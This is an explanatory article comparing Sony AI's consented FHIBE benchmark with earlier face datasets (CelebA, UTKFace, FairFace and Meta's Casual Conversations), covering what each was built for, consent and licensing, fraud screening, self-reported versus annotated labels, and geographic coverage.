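# Sony AI's FHIBE compared with earlier fairness datasets: CelebA, UTKFace, FairFace and Casual Conversations

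## The datasets and what each was built for

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE, pronounced "Feebee") is a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, released in November 2025 by Sony AI, a research subsidiary of the Sony Group. Sony AI built it to test computer vision models, which are programs that find, recognise or describe things in images, for bias. A biased model works worse for some groups of people than for others. The people in the photographs agreed to take part and were paid. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE as an alternative to testing with photographs that researchers took from the web without asking.

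Most earlier work on bias in face analysis relied on photographs of that kind, such as those in the widely used CelebA, UTKFace and FairFace collections. Meta, the owner of Facebook, instead built its two Casual Conversations datasets (CCv1 and CCv2 below) from videos of paid volunteers. Only some of these datasets were originally meant to test fairness, which explains much of what they lack.

### How a fairness test works

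A fairness evaluation needs images, the correct answer for each image, and a label for each person's group. The evaluator runs the model on the images and compares its error rates across groups.

In an invented example, a face detector, a model that draws a box around each face, runs on 1,000 photographs with one face in each, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. It misses 18 faces in group A and 8 in group B. The overall miss rate is low, at 2.6%, but the rate for group B is 8%, four times the 2% rate for group A. If there were only 10 photographs of group B, a single missed face would change that group's rate by ten percentage points, and the comparison would be almost worthless.

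Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, call the ideal outcome of such a test overall accuracy parity and define it as

$$P(h(X)=Y \mid A=a) = P(h(X)=Y \mid A=a') \quad \text{for all groups } a, a'$$

where $X$ is the image, $h(X)$ the model's answer, $Y$ the correct answer and $A$ the person's group. In the invented case the two sides are 0.98 and 0.92, a gap of six points. Tan and colleagues also use stricter or different criteria. Equalized odds, for example, requires equal rates of true positives and of false positives across groups. Every one of these criteria contains the term $A$, so a dataset without group labels is no use for the purpose, however large it is.

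The results of a fairness test also depend on which photographs the evaluator uses. The supplementary information to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) gives scores for face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Each score is the share of same-person pairs that a model accepts when its threshold is set to wrongly accept one in a thousand different-person pairs. On FHIBE, a model called FaceNet scored 0.60 for people who use she/her/hers and 0.82 for people who use he/him/his. Two other models, ArcFace and CurricularFace, had smaller gaps in the same direction (0.87 against 0.98, and 0.97 against 0.99). On IMDB-WIKI, a collection of actors' photographs from the film site IMDB and Wikipedia, FaceNet scored 0.47 for women and 0.51 for men, and the other two models were about level. An auditor who had only IMDB-WIKI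 would have found little or no gender gap. This doesn't prove that FHIBE gives the more accurate answer, since the two datasets differ in many ways besides the people in them.

### Three collections of faces from the web

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, built CelebA to train neural networks to locate faces and predict their visible traits, a task called attribute recognition. They were not studying bias. The dataset has more than eight million attribute labels, which they put at 20 times the size of the largest public dataset of the time. *A Jointly Learned Deep Architecture for Facial Attribute Analysis and Face Detection* (2017) describes it as about 200,000 images of 10,000 people, with each image carrying 40 yes/no labels and the positions of the eyes, nose tip and mouth corners.

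The 40 labels include bangs, eyeglasses, high cheekbones and "chubby". *FineFACE* (2024), a study of fairness in attribute classifiers, lists gender as the only demographic information in CelebA. Researchers who want more have to use other attributes as proxies. Xiang and colleagues did so themselves when they tested face models on CelebAMask-HQ, a derivative of CelebA with outlines around the parts of each face. Its skin label divides their test images into 141 with "pale skin" and 2,683 without. The larger group presumably includes ordinary light skin along with brown and black skin, so comparing the two groups reveals very little about how a model treats dark-skinned people. This is a serious flaw in a fairness test, though not in a label meant to describe a celebrity's appearance.

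UTKFace came out of research on generating a person's face at other ages from a single photograph, described in *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (Zhang, Song and Qi, 2017). Most earlier methods needed photographs of the same person at different ages, which are hard to find. The new method compresses a face into a list of numbers that preserves its personal features, then rebuilds the face from those numbers and a chosen age. Training it requires only a large number of faces with known ages, which the researchers could crawl from the web.

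UTKFace has an unusually wide age range because it was built for research on facial ageing. *Facial Aging and Rejuvenation by Conditional Multi-Adversarial Autoencoder with Ordinal Regression* (2018) reports that it has 23,709 images of people aged 0 to 116, with labels for age, gender and ethnicity. MORPH, a larger ageing dataset in the same study, covers only ages 16 to 77. An ageing model doesn't particularly need an even mix of races, and UTKFace's mix is uneven, with a White share that Tan and colleagues put at 57.6%.

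Kärkkäinen and Joo built *FairFace* (2019) because they thought the public face datasets of the time leaned heavily towards Caucasian faces and contained too few people of other races, including Latinos. They drew 108,501 images from YFCC-100M, a public collection of material from Flickr, and defined seven race groups. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field, they added images in increments to keep the racial mix diverse. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) lists the other labels as two genders and nine age bands, from 0–2 to 70 and over.

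How balanced is the result? Seven equal groups would each hold 14.3% of the images. Tan and colleagues give these shares:

- White 19.1%
- Latino 15.3%
- East Asian 14.2%
- Indian 14.2%
- Black 14.1%
- Southeast Asian 12.5%
- Middle Eastern 10.7%

White faces are still the largest group, at nearly twice the Middle Eastern share, but the dataset is much more racially balanced than UTKFace. However, *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* merged its nine age bands into five and found the dataset imbalanced across them.

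Kärkkäinen and Joo also intended FairFace for training models. They reported that a model trained on it was substantially more accurate on new datasets than models trained on existing ones, and that its accuracy was consistent across race and gender groups.

### Datasets built for testing

*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas and colleagues, 2021) introduced Casual Conversations (CCv1), which was built to measure models rather than train them. Evaluators can use it to check whether a model performs consistently across age, gender, apparent skin type and lighting. It has 45,186 videos of 3,011 people, averaging about a minute each. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) describes these people as paid participants in five US cities, aged 18 to 85.

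Porgali and colleagues at Meta followed with CCv2 in 2023. It has fewer videos (26,467) but more people (5,567), who come from seven countries. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), which uses both versions, reports that participants in CCv2 either read aloud from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* or answer preset questions. This format suits tests of speech recognition as well as vision, but it also means that nearly all the videos show a person talking to a camera.

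FACET (2023), another Meta dataset, is often compared with FHIBE. It is also a fairness benchmark, with about 32,000 licensed images of some 50,000 people, but its demographic labels are annotators' judgements of how the subjects look.

To build FHIBE, Sony AI hired data vendors, which recruit people online for paid tasks. From April 2023, the vendors collected photographs that participants submitted of themselves, sometimes with a second person. The images come from 81 countries and areas, and they date from 2011 to 2024 because participants could submit old pictures. Xiang and colleagues designed the dataset for eight vision tasks, including face detection, face verification and pose estimation (locating body joints). They also used it to question models that answer in words about an image. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) state in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that users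 may train models on it only to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias.

| Dataset | Year | Source | Size | People | Main labels | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2015 (preprint 2014) | Celebrity photographs from the web | About 200,000 images | About 10,000 | 40 yes/no attributes, including gender | Attribute recognition |
| UTKFace | 2017 | Web crawl | 23,709 images | Not stated | Age, gender, ethnicity | Generating older and younger faces |
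| FairFace | 2019 (published 2021) | Flickr | 108,501 images | Not stated | Race, gender, age band | Racially balanced training and testing |
| CCv1 | 2021 | Paid participants, US | 45,186 videos | 3,011 | Age, gender, skin type, lighting | Fairness testing, vision and speech |
| CCv2 | 2023 | Paid participants, seven countries | 26,467 videos | 5,567 | Age, gender, language, disability, location, skin tone | Fairness testing, vision and speech |
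| FHIBE | 2025 | Paid participants, 81 countries and areas | 10,318 images | 1,981 | Age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone, pose, scene and others | Fairness testing across many vision tasks |

FHIBE is the smallest of the six datasets by number of images or videos, and cost is much of the reason. The vendors delivered 28,703 images for nearly $308,500, but only a little over a third of them passed Sony AI's checks. Quality control, legal services and the data platform cost around $450,000 more. The total is more than $70 per published photograph, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project.

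### The case against the existing datasets

Xiang and colleagues justify the expense of FHIBE by arguing that anyone who wants to check a vision model for bias otherwise has five options, all of them bad. The auditor can use a diverse, richly labelled public dataset and accept the legal or ethical risk. The auditor can use one of the few public datasets made with consent, but these are limited and need detailed annotations added. A company can use its own private dataset, which outsiders cannot inspect. The auditor can also use a derivative, still in circulation, of a dataset that its makers quietly retracted, or skip the check.

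The team's post *FHIBE: A New Standard for Ethical AI Evaluation* reduces the five options to a badly sourced public dataset or no check at all. This overstates the case, because CCv1 and CCv2 exist and may be enough for checking whether a face classifier works equally well on older and younger adults. The longer version of the argument is better, and it is strongest for tasks that involve the whole body, where videos of talking heads are little help. Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* is also more careful, claiming that most evaluation datasets lack consent or detailed annotations.

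Xiang and colleagues support the complaint by comparing FHIBE with 27 datasets of people that researchers have used in fairness evaluations. They found that most of the 27 came from internet platforms or other scraped datasets. The makers of seven well-known ones had revoked them, usually without giving a reason, though Xiang and colleagues point to growing criticism of web scraping.

Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a huge set of celebrity photographs, in 2019. Yet two of the three face verification models that Xiang and colleagues tested on FHIBE, ArcFace and CurricularFace, were trained on a "refined" version of it. An evaluation can therefore use consented test images even though the model being tested was trained on a withdrawn dataset.

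These findings are not specific to CelebA, UTKFace or FairFace. The article's prose does not discuss any of the three individually, but their papers are in its reference list, presumably because the datasets are among the 27. The prose also does not name the seven revoked datasets, although it mentions elsewhere that the JANUS face datasets, IJB-A to IJB-D, have been discontinued. CelebA, UTKFace and FairFace are probably not among the seven, because Xiang and colleagues describe the revoked datasets as no longer publicly available, while Tan and colleagues listed all three as public in 2026.

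The general criticisms also apply unevenly to CelebA, UTKFace and FairFace. All three consist of web images, so the objection about permission applies to each. The criticism that existing datasets lack diversity applies much more to UTKFace than to FairFace, at least on race. CelebA doesn't record ancestry, but Liu and colleagues built it to cover attributes such as eyeglasses and hair. If there is a fault, it lies with the later decision to use CelebA as a fairness test.

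### The older datasets in 2026

Researchers still make that decision. *FineFACE* in 2024 called FairFace, UTKFace and CelebA standard benchmarks for the fairness of attribute classifiers, and the description still holds two years later. Tan and colleagues use all three, along with FACET and three other datasets, to compare methods for reducing bias. They use CelebA to test whether a model recognises wavy hair equally well in men and women, and UTKFace to test whether it classifies gender equally well across races.

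In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) built a new benchmark on UTKFace. They showed 1,505 of its faces to eight vision-language models, including GPT-5.2, with 69 questions per face about hiring, law and health care. For many of the questions, the only sound answer is "Cannot tell", because a face cannot reveal whether someone is a doctor or a nurse. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-Vision, guessed on 99% of such questions. They acknowledge that UTKFace limits their analysis because it has only two gender labels and a catch-all racial category, "Other".

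FHIBE could not easily have replaced the older datasets in the first of these studies, because Tan and colleagues train ordinary classifiers as a baseline before they apply any correction, and FHIBE's terms prohibit ordinary training. *FairLens* only tests finished models, and Khazaie and colleagues say their questions would transfer to any set of faces with demographic labels. FHIBE includes cropped faces and such labels, so nothing obvious in the design of *FairLens* required UTKFace.

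## What consent means in each dataset

Writers on image datasets use the word "consent" for several different permissions, and a photograph can come with one of them and lack the rest. Suppose that a wedding guest takes a picture of a friend and posts it online. Four permissions are at stake:

- A copyright licence lets other people copy the picture. It comes from whoever owns the copyright, usually the guest who took it.
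- Consent to be photographed comes from the friend, who may have posed happily.
- Consent to AI use also has to come from the friend. It covers measuring her face, attaching labels such as her age or ancestry, and testing or training models on the result.
- A right to withdraw lets her change her mind later and have the picture removed.

### Photographs from the web

FairFace is harder to judge because its pictures came with a kind of permission. They were drawn from YFCC-100M, where YFCC stands for "Yahoo Flickr Creative Commons". A Creative Commons licence is a standard public notice that lets anyone reuse a work on certain conditions, such as giving credit. Researchers who use such pictures can answer a copyright complaint much better than those who copy whatever a search engine finds. But the photographer grants the licence, and the other people in the picture may not know that it exists.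 Xiang and colleagues write that many dataset developers mistakenly assume that a Creative Commons licence takes care of privacy.

The licence on a FairFace photo is not informed consent, even for a selfie, where the photographer who granted the licence is also the subject. She agreed to let strangers reuse a picture years before FairFace existed, and nobody told her that researchers would crop out her face and attach a race label to it.

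Many of the celebrities in CelebA presumably agreed to be photographed, but that isn't consent to AI use. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) reports that UTKFace came partly from the web and partly from other datasets, so tracing the people in it would be harder than tracing those in CelebA. People who find their faces in CelebA, UTKFace or FairFace can ask for removal, and may have a legal right to it, but they have no agreement with the researchers to rely on.

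UTKFace and FairFace also include babies and children, who are too young to give this kind of consent. The consented datasets leave children out. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, who led the FHIBE project, explains that images of children would have made the dataset more useful and diverse but raised complicated questions of privacy and rights. Hazirbas, Bang and colleagues, who describe CCv2 in *Casual Conversations v2* (2022), left children out for similar reasons. As a result, neither FHIBE nor Meta's datasets can be used to test whether a model works on children.

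| Dataset | Copyright permission | Consent to be photographed or filmed | Consent to AI use | Right to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Unclear (web images) | Often, presumably | No | No consent to withdraw |
| UTKFace | Unclear (web images) | Unknown | No | No consent to withdraw |
| FairFace | Creative Commons source | Unknown | No | No consent to withdraw |
| CCv1 | Videos made for the project | Yes | Yes, in broad terms | No mention in the account of the collection |
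| CCv2 | Videos made for the project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FHIBE | Signed agreement for each image | Yes | Yes, on a signed form | Yes, with replacement of the image |

### How Sony AI obtained consent

Sony AI wrote FHIBE's consent form to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Every subject had to sign it, including the second person in a two-person photograph. Hutiri and Hoag report that signers agreed that their biometric data and images of their faces and bodies could be shared. Signers also agreed that the data could be transferred to the United States and other countries where the law may protect them less. Recruitment messages had to state the pay range and warn that strangers might misuse the pictures, for instance for catfishing or deepfakes.

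Each image also needed a separate copyright agreement. If a friend took the picture, the friend may own the copyright, and the subject's signature on a consent form doesn't change who owns it.

All the project materials were in English, but the participants came from all over the world, so the vendors had to test everyone's English. Each person had two chances to answer at least two of three multiple-choice questions correctly. One example asked which word is closest in meaning to "significant": "unimportant", "important" or "trivial". If every question had three options, someone guessing at random would have a 26% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 45% chance over both. Only a little over half of the people who knew no English would therefore fail, so passing is weak evidence that someone understood a form about biometric data.

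Sony AI also tried to prevent careless or pressured consent. Vendors could not pay participants to recruit their friends, and they could give only ordinary technical support during sign-up, so that they wouldn't rush anyone through the consent form.

Vendors also had to pay participants at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time worked. Before annotation began, they had to report how they had set the hourly rate and calculated the hours, according to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). The median payment to image subjects was 12 times the applicable minimum wage, which might tempt people to ignore the risks. The vendors charged an average of $10.75 per image and each person could submit at most ten, so a full set cost Sony AI about $108 on average, and the vendor presumably kept part of that. This is a modest sum in a rich country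 but may not be in a poor one.

Sony AI removed bystanders from FHIBE's images because they had not signed consent forms. Annotators marked the people in the background, along with details such as number plates and identity documents, and an image-generating model filled in the marked areas. Staff then checked the results. Xiang and colleagues preferred this to blurring faces because a tattoo or birthmark can still identify someone whose face is blurred. About 10% of the images needed these changes. The team ran models for four tasks, including pose estimation and face detection, on images before and after the changes and found no significant difference in performance.

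The team also withheld what each participant had disclosed about height, weight, disability, pregnancy and country of residence, and published only aggregate figures for the whole dataset.

Sony AI did not recruit residents of four US states (California, Illinois, Texas and Washington), mainland China or countries under US sanctions. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason for excluding the four states, but all four have laws on biometric or personal data, so legal risk is the likely explanation.

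### What Meta's participants agreed to

Xiang and colleagues write that CCv2 and the Chicago Face Database, another consented collection, "provide no further details on how consent was obtained". They conclude that, among the datasets they compared, only FHIBE has "robust consent for AI evaluation and bias mitigation".

This description is too harsh for CCv2. Porgali and colleagues report that Meta paid the participants, who explicitly consented to the use of their videos in research and agreed to their use in assessing the fairness of AI models. Questions about attributes such as age, gender and disability were optional, and participants could withdraw their data at any time after collection.

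The main text of the Casual Conversations paper does not describe the wording of the consent form, the risks that Meta disclosed, the rate of pay or how withdrawal works. According to the abstract, participants agreed to fairness assessment, but a later passage allows users of the dataset to train models on the videos. It is unclear whether participants knew their videos could be used for training.

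Xiang and colleagues leave CCv1 out of their discussion of consent. Its participants were paid actors who, according to *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, gave permission "for their likeness to be used for improving AI". This wording is explicit about AI use but very broad. CCv1 videos went into the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build programs that spot faked videos, and the organisers altered videos with deepfakes to make the test. An actor who had agreed to "improving AI" might not have expected that. FHIBE's participants, by contrast, were told that deepfakes were a possible misuse of their pictures.

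Meta's participants consented to AI use, so FHIBE is not unique in having that consent. The claim that FHIBE alone has "robust" consent is right if the word means that outsiders can find out what people agreed to, what risks they were told about and how they can withdraw. Sony AI's documents explain these points far better than Meta's, though not completely. The datasheet template includes a request for the exact language of the consent, but Hutiri and Hoag answer with a three-point summary.

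### What users may do with the images

FHIBE's licence, as summarised in Sony AI's *Data Card*, bans both companies and academics from training models with the dataset, except to detect or reduce bias. Xiang and colleagues give two reasons for the ban. First, a model trained on the test images will do misleadingly well on the test. Second, the ban keeps people's faces and labels out of systems that generate likenesses or guess someone's race or sexual orientation. Xiang told AIhub that the team specifically did not want anyone to train race or gender classifiers on the demographic labels.

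FHIBE also may not be used to test some kinds of systems. Hutiri and Hoag list tools for emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and law enforcement, and certain high-risk applications in education, work, immigration and law. This restriction protects participants from helping to improve systems they may object to, but it also prevents auditors from using FHIBE to check police face recognition systems for racial bias, one of the areas where bias does the most damage.

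The list could complicate studies like *FairLens*, which asked models questions about hiring and law. But Xiang and colleagues evidently consider some such tests acceptable, since they asked the model BLIP-2 about people's occupations and crimes to expose its stereotypes.

Meta's two datasets have different rules on training models. Users may not train any model with the labels in CCv1. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* bases this restriction on the dataset's relatively small size and single country of origin, not on any request from the actors. Porgali and colleagues' *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023) describes CCv2 as mainly for assessing models that are already trained, but it allows training if users leave out the labels for age, gender, disability, and physical adornments and attributes.

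The terms of use for CelebA, UTKFace and FairFace are relatively permissive about model training, because their makers built them with training in mind. Stricter terms could limit the harm to the people shown but could not supply the missing consent, since terms of use are an agreement between a dataset's makers and whoever downloads it.

### Faulty forms and suspected fraud

Of the 28,703 images that vendors delivered for FHIBE, Sony AI rejected 6,868 for poor quality or failure to meet the specifications, and 5,855 for problems with the consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848, from 1,718 people, because it suspected that the person who submitted the picture was not the person in it. In that case, a signed form would be little evidence that the person pictured had consented. In total, Sony AI removed 9,703 images because of problems with forms or doubts about identity, almost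 as many as the 10,318 in the published dataset.

An automated web search flagged only 321 of the suspicious images. The search tool had a false-positive rate of 62%, and the false matches often came from a landmark or similar scenery. It could also miss social media pages behind a login. Human reviewers looked for other signs, such as a landmark in the picture that contradicted the location the participant had given.

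These removals left 2,017 people. The team took a random sample of 400, searched for their pictures by hand, and removed the 14 people it found online (3.5%, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points). If the same rate holds for the 1,600 or so people outside the sample, about 55 of them would also turn up online. This rate doesn't measure fraud, because many honest people post their own photographs, and a dishonest participant could copy a picture from a private account that no search would find.

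Xiang and colleagues suspect that some of their ethical choices made fraud more attractive. Vendors offered more money for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave participants a reason to submit someone else's picture. The minimum-wage rule may have encouraged people to claim to live in countries with higher wages. Participants could also submit old photographs. Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025) explains that the project did not ask for documents such as driving licences, to protect participants' privacy. This made it harder to confirm their identities.

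CCv2 is probably less exposed to this problem because its participants had to read three assigned paragraphs of Dostoevsky on video. Someone who wanted to submit images of another person could easily find a photograph, but not a video of that person reading those paragraphs.

A victim of such a fraud is no better off in FHIBE than in a scraped dataset. She never agreed to AI use, and she is unlikely to exercise a right to withdraw from a dataset she doesn't know she is in.

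### Withdrawal after download

FHIBE participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony AI aims to process requests within 30 days. It checks the person's identity, deletes the images and, where possible, replaces them with others that match on pronoun, age group and ancestry. It then publishes a new version of the dataset and emails all users telling them to delete the old one. Even without a request, it will not keep anyone's data for more than 20 years.

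Some intersectional groups in FHIBE contain only one image, so a close replacement may not exist. After images are replaced, scores from the old and new versions of the dataset are no longer strictly comparable.

The larger difficulty is that Sony AI cannot delete files from other people's computers. Anyone with a valid email address who accepts the terms can download FHIBE immediately, and Hutiri and Hoag state that Sony AI will not track technical usage of the dataset. It therefore depends on users to obey the email. Under its *Privacy Policy*, Sony AI normally keeps a user's details during the relationship and for up to two years afterwards. A researcher who closed an account five years ago could still have the files, and Sony AI might no longer have their address.

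The right to withdraw is still useful because it stops the official copy from spreading further and gives Sony AI a contractual ground for objecting to old copies. The ban on ordinary training also helps, because a model trained on someone's face remains trained on it after the picture is removed, while a fairness test leaves behind a set of scores. Participants in FHIBE accepted that withdrawal would not undo publications or technology that others had already derived from their data. That concession matters less for FHIBE than it would for CCv2, which allows more training.

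### The cost

The vendors' original price was $10.75 per image, but Sony AI rejected so many images that it paid them about $30 for each one it published. The total cost was more than $70 per published image. Xiang and colleagues compare the original price with that of GeoDE, a collection of photographs of objects, which cost $1.08 per image. Consent explains only part of the difference, because FHIBE also needed detailed labels and hard-to-find participants.

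At $30 per usable image, a consented dataset the size of FairFace would cost about $3.3 million in vendor fees alone. Many training sets are far larger, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to collect images this way at the scale training requires.

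## Who labels the people, and where they come from

Sony AI paid partly for information that only the person in a photograph can give. In the scraped datasets, people or programs assigned the group labels based on little more than the picture.

### Labels from strangers

CelebA's 40 yes/no labels came from a professional labelling company, according to *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. The labels include "male", "young", "pale skin" and "attractive". The "young" label can't separate a 50-year-old from an 80-year-old. It also records how old a celebrity looks in one photograph, even though many celebrities' birthdays are public.

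UTKFace gives each person's age in years, gender and race, all estimated rather than reported by the people shown. Estimates were presumably good enough for Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to train an ageing model. Kärkkäinen and Joo cite UTKFace as an example of a dataset whose makers searched the web for phrases such as "Asian boy". Such a search selects pictures by presumed race, age and gender, and Kärkkäinen and Joo worry that it may return only stereotypical faces or favour celebrities.

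Kärkkäinen and Joo hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to label the faces in FairFace. Three workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three more workers judged the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded the image if the new workers did not agree either. The two researchers then trained a model on the labels, ran it on the same images and rechecked by hand the labels that differed from the model's output.

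This is careful work, but discarding the faces the workers disagreed on removes some of the people whose race is hardest to judge, and a model may well do worst on them. If the workers and the model make the same mistake, such as labeling a light-skinned Latino man White, nobody rechecks the image.

Kärkkäinen and Joo also chose FairFace's seven race groups. They started from the US Census Bureau's categories and treated Latino as a race that people can judge from a face. They separated East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Middle Eastern faces because these "look clearly distinct". They dropped Native Americans, Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders after finding very few examples, so FairFace can't be used to test how well a system works on those groups. They considered skin colour too crude a substitute for race, partly because lighting changes it and partly because it did not separate East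 Asian from White faces in their measurements.

In Meta's Casual Conversations datasets (CCv1 and CCv2), participants gave their own age and gender, but annotators judged their skin tone. The annotators used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six steps from I (very light) to VI (dark), for both datasets and also used the ten-step Monk scale for CCv2.

| Dataset | Age | Gender | Race or ancestry | Skin tone |
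|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | "Young", yes/no, judged by labellers | "Male", yes/no, judged by labellers | None | "Pale skin", yes/no, judged by labellers |
| UTKFace | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | None |
| FairFace | Judged by crowdworkers | Judged by crowdworkers | Judged by crowdworkers | None |
| CCv1 | Self-reported | Self-reported | None | Judged by annotators |
| CCv2 | Self-reported | Self-reported | None | Judged by annotators |
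| FHIBE | Self-reported | Pronouns, self-reported | Ancestry, self-reported | Self-reported |

### The case for asking

Xiang and colleagues argue that guessing someone's race or gender from a photograph can entrench stereotypes and cause psychological harm when the guess is wrong. Wrong labels can also make the tests that use them inaccurate.

The invented face detector from the first section missed 2% of 900 faces in group A and 8% of 100 faces in group B. Suppose that labellers put one face in ten in the wrong group, at random. They move 90 faces from A to B and 10 from B to A. The group marked B now contains 90 faces from each real group, so its measured miss rate falls to 5%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from six percentage points to about three. Random labelling mistakes therefore make bias look smaller, and they distort the results for small groups most. Mistakes that are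 not random could make the gap look either smaller or larger.

Asking people to label themselves avoids guesswork, but their answers can still be wrong. Hutiri and Hoag say that FHIBE takes self-reported attributes such as age and pronouns "at face value" because they can't be validated. Older participants were paid more, which gave people in their forties a reason to overstate their age by ten years.

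Sony AI asked for pronouns instead of gender identity or sex because people already use their pronouns in public. Publishing that someone is transgender or intersex could put that person at risk. Xiang and colleagues concede that pronouns may not match a person's appearance in a photo, but say that gender and sex don't reliably match it either. Participants could also choose they/them/theirs or ze/zir/zirs. FHIBE has 10,941 appearances if each person is counted once per image. People who use she/her/hers account for 5,037 of these, and people who use he/him/his account for 5,825. That leaves only about 80 appearances for everyone else, unless many people chose both, and the tables of model scores by pronoun omit these other groups.

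(One passage of Hutiri and Hoag's datasheet includes gender identity and biological sex among the attributes that subjects reported. The datasheet's detailed list of labels has only pronouns, so the passage is probably a mistake.)

The argument for asking about ancestry instead of race is mainly practical. Countries divide people into races differently, the divisions change with politics, and France has strict laws against collecting racial data. Participants in Brazil and Nigeria can both say which part of the world their family comes from. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks: many people have ties to more than one region, some don't know their family history, and scientific disciplines define ancestry differently. Ancestry also may not show in a person's face.

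The broad categories also cause problems. FHIBE participants had to choose at least one of five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) but didn't have to name a subregion. A Black American could reasonably choose Africa, the Americas or both. "Asia" groups people of Iraqi and Japanese descent together unless they also gave a subregion, whereas FairFace separates Middle Eastern and East Asian faces.

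### When a stranger's guess is the better label

For some questions, how people look to others matters more than how they identify. Suppose an employer's software ranks applicants partly by their photographs and marks down those who look Black. Because it doesn't have their family histories, it could mark down a dark-skinned applicant of South Indian descent and spare an applicant of African descent who looks White. A test would show this bias more clearly if it grouped people by how strangers perceive their race rather than by self-reported ancestry. The same applies to studies of human prejudice, which also responds to appearance.

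Self-reported labels are better when the question is whether a product works as well for members of a certain group as for other people. If a face detector keeps missing a woman whom strangers take for a man, those misses should still count as errors on women.

FHIBE partly addresses the objection. It records apparent traits, including skin tone, hair type and facial hair, alongside ancestry and pronouns, so an auditor can examine whether a model reacts to long hair or to something else. But it doesn't record which race or gender a stranger would perceive. Users may add annotations, but the terms forbid them to infer a subject's gender, race or ethnicity, so they probably can't fill this gap. FairFace is more suitable for a test based on perceived race, if the auditor accepts its seven categories.

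### The trouble with skin tone

FHIBE participants chose one of six colours, each matched to a Fitzpatrick type, to describe their natural skin tone, then chose again for how their skin looked in the photograph. The second label, apparent skin tone, is the least reliable of the labels Sony AI checked against its own staff's judgement.

To check label quality, three of Sony AI's quality specialists labelled a random sample of 500 images, and the team compared their answers with those from two vendors. It measured agreement with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of answers two people share divided by the number of different answers they gave between them. When each person picks a single option, the average coefficient is the share of exact matches. Apparent skin tone scored 0.53 for one vendor and 0.48 for the other, facial hairstyle 0.94 and 0.96, and body pose 0.80 and 0.92. In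 a separate check on 70 images, the two vendors' labels for apparent skin tone scored 0.55 when compared with each other.

Two people choosing among six skin types at random would match about 17% of the time, so these labels do carry information. The measure is also strict, because it counts a disagreement between types IV and V the same as one between types I and VI. Most mismatches may be between neighbouring types, but the published scores don't show how far apart the mismatched labels were.

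The scores also don't show whether the participant or the checker was right. Participants know their own skin, while checkers see only a photograph, perhaps one taken under yellow light. Hutiri and Hoag themselves list skin tone reporting among the subjective parts of the work. The main article reports agreement on attributes in general as above 80% within each vendor and 70% between vendors, but doesn't mention that agreement on skin tone was much lower.

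Comparing FHIBE's lightest and darkest skin types is probably safe. A small difference between types III and IV is not very reliable, and auditors would do better to merge neighbouring types before comparing them. Meta's use of annotators doesn't solve this problem, since they also had to judge skin from video.

### Wide coverage, uneven shares

The claim that earlier consented datasets have little geographic diversity is plainly true of CCv1, which comes entirely from the United States. CCv2 is more diverse, but none of its seven countries is in Europe or Africa. Xiang and colleagues give the following percentages for FHIBE's and FACET's images and Meta's videos, though the FACET figures are estimates.

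| | FHIBE | CCv1 | CCv2 | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6 | 0 | 49.8 | 36.2 |
| North America | 6.0 | 100 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Europe | 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 49.8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4.2 | 0 | 42.5 | 3.5 |
| High-income economies | 11.5 | 100 | 7.7 | 54.0 |
| Upper-middle-income economies | 14.5 | 0 | 50.5 | 45.0 (both middle bands) |
| Lower-middle-income economies | 71.5 | 0 | 41.8 | – |
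| Low-income economies | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

FHIBE covers 81 countries and areas, but far from evenly. More than 85% of its images come from Africa or from Asia and Oceania. Only about 450 come from Europe, although Xiang and colleagues believe FHIBE is the first public dataset of people to include images collected with consent in the European Union.

The income figures are more lopsided still. Nearly three-quarters of the images come from lower-middle-income economies, a World Bank band that includes India and Kenya. Low-income economies supply roughly 30 images. Their 0.3% share is smaller than in FACET, and FHIBE therefore offers almost no evidence about how models work in the poorest countries. (FHIBE's four income shares add up to 97.8%, so a small part of the dataset is missing from the breakdown.)

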